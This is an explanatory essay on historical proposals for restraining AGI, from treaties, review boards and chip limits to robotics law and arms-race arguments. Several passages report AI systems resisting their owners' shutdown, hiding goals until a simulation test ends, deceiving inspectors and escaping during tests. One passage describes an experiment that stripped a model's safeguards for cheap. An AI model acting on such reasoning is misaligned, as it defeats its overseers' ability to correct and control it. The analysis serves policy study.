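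Wilson argued that all states should join the treaty but did not say what to do about those that refused. This is a serious gap, because his own argument for a global treaty assumed that dangerous research would move to any country left outside it. Even the United States had stayed out of the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Cartagena Protocol. In his popular article, Wilson also listed the Biological Weapons Convention, but Wallach notes that the Senate approved it in December 1974. The Montreal Protocol, his model for voting, restricts trade with non-member countries in the chemicals it controls. He could have proposed similar restrictions, although a country that expected AGI to make it rich and powerful might have accepted a large loss of trade.

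McGinnis took the failure to end the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea as evidence that a ban on AI would fail too. Wilson, writing about the same failure, emphasised how hard it is to remove such weapons once states possess them, which is a reason to act early. A treaty signed in 2013 would not have required any government to give up an AGI, because none existed. That might have made the treaty easier to sign, but it would not have made compliance easier to verify.

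### Routes to a treaty

Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, considered which organisation might produce such an agreement, though none of the routes looked easy. They also included geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the environment to counter climate change.

| Route | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties | Only a member state or certain UN bodies can put a subject on the agenda |
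| UN Economic and Social Council | A broad remit, and more than 3,500 campaigning and expert groups with some right to be consulted | Only a state can propose treaty text, and the council is not a major maker of treaties |
| World Health Organization | Experience with genetic engineering and nanotechnology | AI lies outside its remit; it had produced only one treaty, on tobacco |
| UNESCO | An existing commission on the ethics of science | It usually prefers rules that are not binding |
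| OECD | Scientific and economic influence | It had 34 members, all developed countries |
| UN Environment Programme | Experience with treaties on the ozone layer and hazardous waste | AI seems to lie outside its remit |
| A new international body | It could cover every technology and involve outside experts | An existing organisation or a conference would have to create it |

Wilson and Baum thought a new body was perhaps the best option. It would first study the benefits, risks and ethics of the technologies, and might later draft a treaty. Their precedent was the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of governments and private organisations that drafted CITES. The plan was more modest than the one in Wilson's article. A body that only studied AI would have needed no inspectors and would not have threatened anyone's research, so states might have accepted it long before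 they accepted a regulator.

AI was the technology that fitted least well within the existing organisations. Wilson and Baum placed it outside the remit of both the health and environment agencies, which were already working on nanotechnology and some of the risks from engineered organisms. AI therefore had no natural sponsor within the United Nations, and a government would have had to raise the subject.

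They also warned of "treaty fatigue". Some poor countries could not afford to administer more agreements, while some rich ones disliked international law or did not want to spend more on it. They thought relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe might overcome this fatigue. But a treaty made after an AGI catastrophe might come too late, because any survivors might no longer be able to control the machines. Even an imminent threat might leave too little time to negotiate, as Goertzel and Pitt had feared.

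Baum himself later put more weight on persuading AI researchers than on imposing rules from outside. Turchin and Denkenberger raised a different doubt, that an inspection agency able to enforce a ban would amount to a world government. Wilson's treaty would have created part of such an authority by letting international officials inspect laboratories and having either the experts or an international court enforce the rules.

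## How would governments have restricted AGI research or computer hardware?

Wilson's treaty would have obliged governments to regulate dangerous research, so each would have needed a way to do so domestically. Most writers wanted to control the researchers, but Anthony Berglas and Gwern Branwen focused on computer chip factories.

Hanson had hoped that AGIs themselves would obey the law. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, argued that governments would have to regulate the people building an AGI before it worked. They reasoned that a machine far more powerful than the state could evade monitoring, resist punishment, and find gaps in fixed rules such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

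### Review boards

Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a board to review AI projects, modeled on the institutional review boards that oversee medical and social research at universities. Those boards must approve a drug trial, for example, before it begins. If the AI board found that a project was related to AGI, it could supervise the project, limit its funding, or ban some or all of the work, while encouraging research on safety measures. It could act without evidence that a particular project was dangerous, because Yampolskiy and Fox thought AGI research was unethical unless careful safety design came first.

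The medical model does not fit AGI very well. An institutional review board mainly protects study participants, but an AGI project might have none, and the danger would be to everyone else. Biosafety committees are a closer match because they review experiments that could harm people outside the laboratory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), which cites Yampolskiy and Fox among many calls for such boards, bases its committee's structure on biosafety committees and adds features from human and animal research committees.

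Yampolskiy and Fox described a second kind of review, for an existing AI that its builders kept confined. Experts would check each question before anyone put it to the machine. A question was safe if people had already worked out the possible answers and could verify the right one without the machine's help. For instance, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years, but it could not introduce a treatment that the machine had designed for its own purposes. Yampolskiy and Fox conceded that a machine cleverer than the reviewers could outwit them, so this review would help mainly while the AI was below human level.

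### A project before the board

Suppose a university team in 2013 asks for $1 million to build a program that can learn any computer game from the picture on the screen, without new code for each game. The board could read the proposal and the team's earlier papers, inspect the code, and check how much computing power the team planned to use. It could also test the program on games the team had not chosen. But none of this would show whether the same method could learn chemistry or run a company.

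Even very good reviewers would raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous projects would be rare. Suppose one proposal in a thousand would lead to AGI, and the board flags 90 per cent of the dangerous proposals and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 51 in every thousand, and banning them all would stop more than fifty harmless projects for every dangerous one.

Supervision would be much easier to justify. The board could let the game project start but require the team to report if the program learned a kind of task that nobody had designed it for, or began to rewrite its own code. The board could then stop the work, if progress was slow enough for its members to meet and decide.

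A team that wanted less attention could apply separately for money to work on vision, memory and planning, each of which would look like narrow AI. It could also call its project safety research. The board would find that claim hard to judge, because the safety research that Yampolskiy and Fox most wanted was itself work towards AGI that would provably keep human-friendly values while improving itself.

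Researchers could avoid review more simply by using private money. A university board has power over researchers who need the university's approval or a public grant. If an investor gave the game team its $1 million, the researchers could resign, rent an office and continue without showing anyone the proposal. They would not need to buy many computers, since Amazon and Google already rented out computing power by the hour. A government could make review compulsory for everyone, as Posner wanted for dangerous science, and fine or prosecute those who avoided it. But officials would still have to find the team, which would look like any other small software company.

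### Agencies and rules about values

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that James Hughes wanted governments to treat AGI like earlier technologies, with state agencies responsible for it and cooperating internationally. He opposed outlawing AGI, so these agencies would have managed the research and its products. An agency can have authority over companies as well as universities, so it could also regulate privately funded teams. Agencies already use tools such as licences, inspections and fines. Another writer, Daley, proposed only a government panel on AGI issues.

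Agencies usually work best when they can see a product and the harm it does. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, was already attracting calls for regulation, and regulators could study the 2010 "flash crash" of the stock market, to which automated trading had contributed. But Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that rules on AI applications would extend to basic research on AGI. If an AGI became dangerous in the laboratory, an agency that waited for a product would act too late. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that established industries would lobby to speed AGI up or hold it back to suit their own interests.

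Bill Hibbard called for international regulation of the finished machine, to ensure that AGIs valued the long-term well-being of humans. Hans Moravec recommended laws requiring developers to program AGIs to be safe and subservient to human desires. Anyone could build an AGI under such rules if it had the required values. But the two standards can conflict. If a smoker asked for cigarettes, a subservient machine would fetch them, while one concerned with long-term well-being might refuse. Hibbard gave little detail, so it is unclear who would have settled such questions or what would have happened to a developer who broke the rule.

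Inspectors would also have needed a way to find out what a machine valued. One possibility was a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes by predicting how people would answer moral questions. Yampolskiy and Fox objected that a machine could predict those answers without being motivated to act well. They thought source code was more promising, because an AI, unlike a person, can show its code to inspectors. But if the machine became better at deceiving people than at proving its goodwill, its apparent benevolence would do more harm than good.

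Hibbard later suggested testing AGI designs in a simulation of the real world, which would at least let regulators act before release. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that a simulated world cannot be completely sealed, because people must observe it to learn anything, and observing it lets some information out. A machine might also hide its goals until the test was over.

### Berglas's limit on computers

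In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, an essay he revised until 2012, Berglas (2008) proposed making it illegal to build faster computer chips. He turned to hardware because he thought that preventing people from building intelligent computers was like trying to stop the spread of knowledge. Sotala and Yampolskiy incorrectly describe him as also wanting to stop AGI research.

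He thought a small team anywhere might find the last few ideas needed for AGI. He estimated that the genetic difference that makes people cleverer than chimpanzees might amount to only 0.01 megabytes of data, which suggested to him that few insights might be missing. This is weak evidence, because he multiplied several guesses together, and a short set of instructions can still be very hard to discover. His argument about chips is stronger. Making them requires ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery, and large teams of specialists in many fields, so nobody could make them in a garage, where McGinnis imagined AI researchers working.

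Berglas compared his ban to controls on nuclear fuel, which is much harder to make than the rest of a bomb. He argued that people would not accept a cheap car that ran on plutonium, even if the car were safe. His ban would apply to chips based on their speed, regardless of the buyer's purpose, so officials would not have to decide what counted as AGI.

Berglas thought existing computers might already be powerful enough for AGI. Desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and he guessed that this task took at least 0.01 per cent of the brain, so about ten thousand of them might match a whole brain. He therefore wanted governments, ideally, to reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. He suggested that a 10-megahertz processor with one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop computer of 1990, could run nearly every useful application except games with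 elaborate graphics.

Berglas estimated that such a machine was a thousand times weaker than a current one, so it would take ten million of them to match a brain. Criminals had built networks of up to about 350,000 hijacked computers. A network of that size would have had the power of 35 brains if it used ordinary machines, but about 3.5 per cent of the power of one brain if it used the weaker ones. These figures don't account for the time lost in communication between computers, but they show why Berglas wanted to go beyond a freeze.

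Destroying computers would be far harder than stopping their manufacture. Officials would have to search homes and offices for hundreds of millions of machines, and many owners would hide them. Weather forecasters, engineers and many scientists would also lose tools they needed, a loss Berglas hardly considered.

A simple freeze on hardware would have been easier, but it might have come too late. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and Bostrom's estimate of about 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 could perform about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The units are only roughly comparable, but this made it about a hundred times more powerful than a brain by Moravec's estimate and a tenth as powerful by Bostrom's. Berglas thought that AI researchers were held up mainly by not knowing how to write the software, so a freeze would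 not have slowed them much at first. He hoped for a delay of "a few decades or centuries", but he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

### Branwen on chip factories

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen, an independent writer, examined the same weak point in much more detail. The essay considers whether governments could interrupt the doubling of transistors on a chip every couple of years. It is mainly about emulating human brains, which would need enormous computing power. An AGI written from scratch might need far less, so slowing chip progress could make that kind of AGI more likely to come first. Branwen claimed to have shown only that slowing the trend might be feasible, not that it was desirable.

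The rising cost of chip factories was part of the evidence. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese company TSMC expected one of its plants to cost more than $9.3 billion in 2012. Branwen quoted claims that the cost doubled every three or four years, although the figures for 1998 to 2010 imply a doubling about every seven. His essay suggests that a leading factory might cost more than $100 billion, after inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) puts the cost at up to $20 billion, including research on the manufacturing process. Costs therefore rose more slowly than Branwen suggested they might, but $20 billion is still far more than a small company or a secret group of enthusiasts could afford.

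The industry was also concentrated. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old standard, but only five could make them at about 20 nanometres. The factories would be hard to hide, since one used 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity and another had 400,000 square feet of dust-free rooms. Small factories offered no easy way to evade a rule, because chips become cheaper to make with large volumes and long experience. Moving production to them would raise prices and slow progress, as the regulators intended.

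A government could first withdraw subsidies from chip research, then regulate it, and finally penalise companies that continued it. Branwen expected that if all the research ended, manufacturers would still make existing chips somewhat more cheaply, but prices would soon level off.

The 2011 floods in Thailand were a rough test of how much a few factories matter to hardware progress. They hit an area with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. The storage company Backblaze's costs per gigabyte took two years to return to their earlier level. Branwen predicted that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. Mergers had also reduced competition among hard drive makers, so the floods probably do not explain the whole slowdown. But they suggest that hardware progress may not catch up quickly after an interruption.

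The plan needed the cooperation of every government with advanced chip factories, and Branwen thought China was very unlikely to cooperate. In 2012 the leading factories seemed to be in the United States and allied countries, but the designer of a Chinese processor expected to catch up with Intel by about 2031. Even a successful limit would raise the price of computing for everyone, including people in poor countries, and Branwen warned that slower economic growth causes deaths.

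A limit on chips would still affect the game team if it found a private investor, because it would have to use the same chips as everyone else, but it could buy or rent more of them. To prevent that, a government would have to monitor large orders and rentals as well as factories, which is closer to how present-day chip controls work. Officials might then notice a team that needed thousands of processors, and the review board could examine its project, but they would miss programmers who needed only a few ordinary computers. In 2013 nobody knew how much computing power an AGI would need.

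## Why did robotics law say so little about general AI?

The people who proposed review boards and limits on chips were mostly computer scientists and independent writers. Law professors had been writing about intelligent machines since at least 1992, but they usually asked who should be responsible for the harm a machine causes, and rarely whether anyone should build general AI.

### Robots in court

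In his 1992 article on AI trustees, Lawrence Solum also asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights. Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) dealt with the more practical question of how the law should treat programs that were already buying and selling on people's behalf. They suggested treating such a program as its operator's legal agent, able to bind the operator to a contract much as an employee can bind an employer.

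In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal lawyer, considered what a court should do when a robot does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The court could treat the robot as a tool and punish whoever used it. It could punish a programmer or user who should have foreseen the offence. Or it could convict the robot itself, if the robot had the knowledge or intent the crime requires.

Ugo Pagallo covered crimes, contracts and civil wrongs in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). He borrowed an idea from Roman law, which let a master give a slave a fund to trade with and limit his liability to that fund. A robot's owner might do the same. In 2014, Patrick Hubbard argued that American law on dangerous products already struck a reasonable balance between compensating victims and encouraging inventors. That September, the EU-funded research project RoboLaw published guidelines for regulators on driverless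 cars, surgical robots, artificial limbs and care robots.

Some of this was speculative, since no robot in 2010 could have formed a criminal intent. But these writers mostly imagined one machine and one dispute, with a court still in charge. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) cites an example from a 2014 article on liability by David Vladeck. Vladeck asked whether it would be fair to make the manufacturers of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, pay if they had built in a rule against harming people and HAL had learned to defy it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared something close to this, but Vladeck was asking who should pay for the harm.

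### Calo's framework

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, tried to explain what made robots different from earlier technology. His draft was public by March 2014, when Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) printed part of the abstract. In the published version, Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, took the internet as his model. The internet connected people cheaply over any distance, so courts had to decide, for instance, whether a company with a website in California could face a lawsuit in Pennsylvania. Calo expected robots to unsettle the law through three features of their own:

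- Embodiment: a robot combines software with the ability to do physical harm. The law had tolerated a good deal of harm from the internet, such as lost privacy, but would probably be stricter about broken bones.
- Emergence: a robot may do useful things that its operators could not predict. Amazon bought the robotics company Kiva Systems because its machines did not organise a warehouse as a person would.
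- Social valence: people react to robots as though they were alive. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a military robot.

Emergence causes much of the legal difficulty, because courts assign blame according to what people intended or could foresee. One artist wrote a program that bought random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where he lived, many criminal statutes would not apply to him because he had not intended the purchase. Calo feared that physical robots would leave people injured with nobody to blame. Owners might use robots too much if they never had to pay for such injuries, or not use them at all if they feared unlimited liability.

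He also thought the government lacked expertise. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo 2014), a paper for the Brookings Institution, began with customers who complained that their Toyotas accelerated unexpectedly. The road safety agency could not analyse the software and had to ask NASA, which found no electronic cause. Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011, but defined them so broadly that the law covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to write a new definition. Calo wanted a permanent federal body that would advise courts, legislatures and other agencies but make no rules, at least at first. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* was sceptical even of this, because of how other bureaucracies had developed.

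Calo deliberately left general AI aside. He contrasted himself with Herbert Simon, who in the 1960s called himself "radical" about technology but "conservative" about its effects. Simon expected computers to do almost everything people can, whereas Calo thought robots would improve mostly by solving known technical problems and becoming cheaper, but that even this would disrupt society and the law "long before the advent of science fiction." He promised his readers no references to HAL or C3PO. University of Washington's *Robotics and the law* (2015), a summary of the article, also noted that he dismissed such drama early on. The Brookings paper does describe some emergent behaviour as "potentially catastrophic", but in a passage about trading algorithms and the flash crash of 2010.

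Calo's framework could have covered AGI. A generally intelligent machine would be an extreme case of emergence, since nobody could list in advance what it might do. But Calo treated emergence mainly as a problem of deciding who was to blame after something went wrong. If people may be unable to stop a machine, deciding what to do before anyone switches it on is more urgent.

### The evidence for silence, and an exception

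In 2010 McGinnis remarked that legal scholars had paid little attention to AI in general. A few years later Scherer described "radio silence" on how to regulate AI. He thought the law of robots was somewhat better developed, and pointed to Calo, Hallevy and Hubbard. As late as 2024, Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that lawyers had said relatively little about whether to regulate AI as a technology, though there was excellent work on particular uses.

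These statements agree, but none of them is based on a count of articles, and anyone who writes for a law review has a reason to claim that the subject is new. Posner, McGinnis and Wilson did discuss catastrophe from AI before 2015, though none of them was working in robotics law.

The main exception in that field was the work of Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, who published *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* in a robotics journal in 2009. Officials in Japan and South Korea expected robots to share homes and streets with people by about 2030. Unlike factory robots, which can work behind a fence, household robots will meet situations that their designers never imagined. Weng and colleagues wanted such robots to have "safety intelligence", a set of restrictions on the robot's AI that exist only to protect people. They doubted that Asimov's laws of robotics could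 serve this purpose.

They also considered the ban on AGI that Sotala and Yampolskiy later listed under relinquishment. They started from the safety of household machines. If a robot has values of its own, rules about its motors and sensors are not enough to make it safe. Few robotics lawyers followed the same reasoning, though anyone who studied emergence could have.

### Why lawyers looked elsewhere

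Lawyers usually start from a dispute or a product. By 2014 several states had laws on driverless cars, and patients were suing over robotic surgery. No one had been harmed by AGI, and there were no statutes on it to interpret. The people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider failed even though they could identify a particular machine, which opponents of AGI could not do.

The belief that AGI was remote must also have mattered. The AAAI panel had been sceptical, and lawyers had no better way to forecast the technology than its members did. But a computer that claims constitutional rights was just as remote in 1992, and Solum wrote about it anyway. He could because courts already had rules about who counts as a person, just as Hallevy could use existing rules about criminal intent. Such rules don't fit human extinction, because no defendant or court would remain afterwards. The habit of working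 from cases seems the better explanation, because it influenced even the speculative work.

Another reason, according to Scherer, is that the usual tools of regulation seemed badly suited to AI. Developers need little visible equipment and may live in different countries. They often build on components that other people wrote years earlier for other purposes, and outsiders may be unable to see a dangerous flaw in the result. These difficulties would have discouraged scholars who wanted to propose workable rules.

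Some scholars also worried that talk of catastrophe would distract governments from present harms. The clearest statement of this worry came in 2017, when Calo warned policymakers against giving an "AI apocalypse" disproportionate attention. In his 2015 article, he had attributed his silence on general AI to his cautious view of the technology.

Given what people knew in 2014, most of these scholars reasonably left AGI alone. Injured patients needed answers, and Nevada's mistake showed how easily legislators could write a bad rule even for a machine they could inspect. Work on ordinary robots also proved useful later, when Scherer drew on Calo's account of emergence. A federal commission that understood software would have helped a government facing AGI too. But these reasons don't justify nearly the whole field working on other things. A few more articles on how to define AGI research or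 inspect a laboratory would have taken little attention away from driverless cars.

### Haney's criticism

Brian Haney, a recent law graduate who ran a technology company, was much less forgiving. In *The Perils and Promises of Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that legal scholars had denied or ignored the speed of progress in AI and given regulators misguided advice. He considered AGI an immediate danger, so he rejected Calo's contrast between an apocalypse and more immediate harms.

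His main technical evidence was deep reinforcement learning, which DeepMind developed in 2013, shortly before Google bought the company. In reinforcement learning, a program chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new situation. It tries to learn the value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus the best total it can expect afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, a reward of 100 three steps away is worth about 73 now. A computer game has too many possible screens for a program to store a value for every action on each screen, so a neural network estimates the values from past play. The same method can learn many different games, much like the imaginary university project that came before the review board.

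Calo had written that nothing in machine learning suggested that people would soon be able to model even the intelligence of other mammals. Haney replied that reinforcement learning "quite literally" models human decision making. This reply is weak because its equations describe any agent that pursues a reward, regardless of how intelligent the agent is. A program that learns one game after another also falls far short of Haney's test for AGI, the ability to accomplish any goal.

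Haney's conclusion has held up better than his argument. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI expected AGI before 2029 and the head of Google DeepMind gave it an even chance by 2030. Both run companies trying to build AGI, but a survey of thousands of AI scientists also estimated an even chance by 2047.

Haney unfairly presented McGinnis as the leading example of scholars who dismiss an AI apocalypse as science fiction. McGinnis thought strong AI was plausible and wanted to fund friendly AI partly to remove the existential danger. Haney also warned that oversight of American companies might let China or Russia build AGI first, which is close to McGinnis's reason for opposing heavy regulation.

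Haney gave no example of a regulator who made a worse decision because of the silence about general AI, so he did not show that it misled regulators. His own advice would also have been hard to use. He wanted regulators to plan for foreign competition, a "lone wolf" who builds AGI alone, researchers who abuse their knowledge, and machines that escape control. His practical suggestion was an AGI that would regulate other AI systems, but he admitted that people would have to contain it too and make sure that no other system could overpower it. The silence probably left governments less time to prepare, which is a real loss but less serious than misleading regulators.

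### Scherer's certification scheme

Some legal work had already begun to deal with the problem. Scherer was a practising lawyer, and a draft of his article circulated in 2015. He thanked several people for comments, including Luke Muehlhauser, who had helped write the first draft of the 2013 survey.

Scherer distinguished between losing local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and losing general control, when nobody can. He used an example from a standard AI textbook in which programmers tell a machine to minimise human suffering, and the machine works out that the surest way is to kill everyone. Such a machine might understand what its programmers meant and be indifferent to it. Scherer did not say how likely such a disaster was, but he wrote that if it proved to be more than a theoretical possibility, governments would have to act before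 any harm occurred.

He thought regulation was feasible because large companies were taking over the field. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in 2013 and 2014, and a regulator can find Google much more easily than a programmer in a garage. He proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which would work as follows:

1. A new agency defines AI, subject to the legislature's approval, and reviews the definition from time to time.
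2. A developer tests its system in a closed environment. The agency might forbid tests on networked computers, on machines that can move objects, or on systems above a certain level of computing power.
3. The developer hands over its source code and test results. The agency runs its own tests and judges whether the system might injure people, whether its goals match human interests, and whether people can control it.
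4. If a certified system causes harm, victims must prove negligence to win damages. If the companies responsible cannot pay, the agency covers the shortfall from a fund.
5. If an uncertified system causes harm, victims need not prove that anyone was careless. They can recover the whole sum from any company that developed, sold or operated it.

Companies could still sell uncertified AI, but they would risk far larger damages, so most would have a reason to seek approval. Officials would not have the power to ban a product, a power Scherer thought would hold back innovation.

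The scheme suits accidents better than catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected loss is at most $10 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The scheme would also exempt tests that follow the agency's rules from strict liability, though an AGI might first escape during a test. Scherer recognised part of the problem, writing that if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk, governments might need something like the American system for drugs, which no company may sell without approval.

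### Law reviews since 2024

More recent articles treat catastrophe as a main reason for regulation. Arbel and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during research and development, as a precaution, instead of waiting for particular uses of AI. They described an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent roughly $200 to remove the safeguards from a language model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating a deadly pandemic. The experiment also exposes a gap in Scherer's plan to use licences to stop distributors from modifying a certified system, because a licence will not deter someone who wants to start a pandemic.

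Salib and Goldstein list other recent proposals. Gabriel Weil would change the rules on damages for harm from advanced AI, including by imposing strict liability. Chinmayi Sharma would make AI engineering a licensed profession with its own malpractice standards, which would give Joy's oath the legal force it lacked.

Salib and Goldstein argued that rules aimed at people will fail once AIs can act without human oversight. Under present law an AGI would be its owner's property. If its goals differed from the owner's, the owner would want to reprogram it or switch it off, and the AGI would want to prevent that. They would then be in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better by striking first, whatever the other did, even though both would lose heavily in a fight.

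Their remedy was to let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue. People and AGIs could then make many small trades, such as computing power for a cure for a disease. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to an AGI, and trade with people is worth 10 a year. An AGI that expects its owner to switch it off next year would gain more by fighting, but one that expects to trade for decades would gain more from peace.

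This resembles Hanson's plan for living with AGIs under shared laws, and it faces some of the same objections. Salib and Goldstein replied that even if AGIs became better than people at everything, they could still gain by concentrating on what they did best and leaving some work to people. The example of Britain's working horses also counts against this, because an AGI might decide that the land and energy people use are worth more to it than anything people can sell.

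## Were the arguments that restraint could not work sound?

Robotics lawyers mostly did not write about AGI, but many of the people who did argued that nobody could restrain it. Some of their claims were about technology, namely that AGI research is cheap, easy to hide and impossible to define. Others were about politics, chiefly that rival states would race ahead or cheat on any agreement. The rest were about history, such as that nobody has ever permanently given up a technology like AGI, or that people eventually build whatever they can.

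Writers often treated the difficulty of detecting violations and governments' desire to win as a single argument, though each claim needs its own evidence. Better instruments might help if a treaty would fail because inspectors could not find a laboratory, but if it would fail because each government wants to win, governments might only use them to learn how far behind they are.

### Secret programmes and first strikes

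James Miller made the political argument most vividly in *Singularity Rising* (2012). He expected an obedient machine far more intelligent than humans to give its owner control of everything, including the ability to shut down rival projects immediately. Governments might therefore rush to build one even if they knew that haste could produce a machine that destroyed the world. They would face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as an AGI and an owner who wants to switch it off.

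Miller illustrated this with imaginary orders from an American president to his generals, several of which he posted on LessWrong under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In one, the Chinese programme consists of twenty software engineers, too few for the CIA to penetrate. The president considers letting each country watch the other's programme, then realises both would build a fake one for the observers and run the real one in secret. In another, the Chinese project is large enough for spies to find, so the president has it bombed. In the most extreme, the spies know the Chinese are about to switch on their machine but don't know where it is, so the president orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs.

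The president in that last story thinks a Chinese AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Fallout and biological weapons from the war would eventually kill everyone too unless an American AI cleaned them up, and he is 90 per cent confident of having one within fifteen years. Even if that AI were certain to be friendly, he would be killing more than a billion people to cut the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 10. If the AI had more than about an 11 per cent chance of being unfriendly, the war would make extinction more likely. He expects the extra time to make his AI very safe, so the war can still reduce the risk on his estimates, but a modest error in his team's forecast would mean that it increased the risk.

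As arguments against a treaty, the stories also depend on incompatible facts. Inspectors could visit any project that spies can locate well enough to bomb, and a project that nobody can find can't be bombed without attacking the whole country. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. Their proposal, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* examines, faces the same difficulty, because a state would have to detect a project in time to sabotage it, and a state that could do that could also check compliance with a treaty.

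In 2012 nobody knew whether twenty engineers could build an AGI unnoticed. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the view that AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapon, but pointed out that advanced research usually needs large investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. Miller's conclusion therefore holds if AGI needs only a few good ideas and ordinary computers, but not if it needs an enormous and expensive project.

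Governments have accepted very intrusive inspections when they wanted an agreement enough. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. For thirteen years, they watched every truck that left the gate to make sure that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Their job was easier than inspecting AI because a missile is large and has to leave by road, while an AI program can be sent over a network.

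Governments can also limit an agreement to what they can observe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two countries never agreed on a number. That August, they and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. A similar agreement on AGI might have covered only very large projects. It would have been worth having if small teams were unlikely to build AGI, and nearly useless otherwise.

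The fear of cheating persists. In an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. If they are right, the United States should refuse a treaty that relies on trust. But their argument is also a reason to demand inspections, because the country that would obey anyway has the most to gain from them.

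### Would danger make rivals cooperate?

People who thought regulation hopeless often compared AGI to nuclear weapons, which had spread despite efforts to stop them. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered where that comparison fails. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual.

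Shulman and Armstrong (2011) contrasted nuclear weapons with an AI able to improve itself rapidly. The world can live with one more nuclear power, because deterrence is fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. Such an AI would endanger every state as soon as someone developed it, through an accident or by giving its owner military dominance. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, but if AI sped up research enough, a lead of only a few months could put one country many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely.

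But Shulman and Armstrong also thought an AI agreement would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. AI research needs no rare radioactive materials, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. Governments that discover a violation of a nuclear agreement can still punish the state responsible. But a state that secretly built a self-improving AI might become too powerful to punish, so inspectors would have to catch it before it finished. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons but would find it harder to coordinate.

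Their argument shows that fear could lead to cooperation or to a faster race, depending on whether a government is more afraid of the machine or of its rival. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This is sensible if the main danger is what the foreign power would do with an obedient machine, but winning the race is worth very little if the machine would probably kill everyone no matter who built it.

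It is hard to predict from history which fear would prevail. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and judged it extremely improbable from informal calculations. A more formal study followed only after the first tests. Shulman and Armstrong observed that this is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe, since the risk looked so small that they never had to choose.

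AI might make inspection easier. Sotala and Yampolskiy described Shulman's idea of a machine inspector that could report only violations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had worked out a version for software copies of human minds. Two countries that distrusted each other would each supply copies to a joint team, which would look for violations in both countries. Any member could raise an alarm, but only in public messages too short to conceal a code. The countries would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they would forget any military secrets they had seen.

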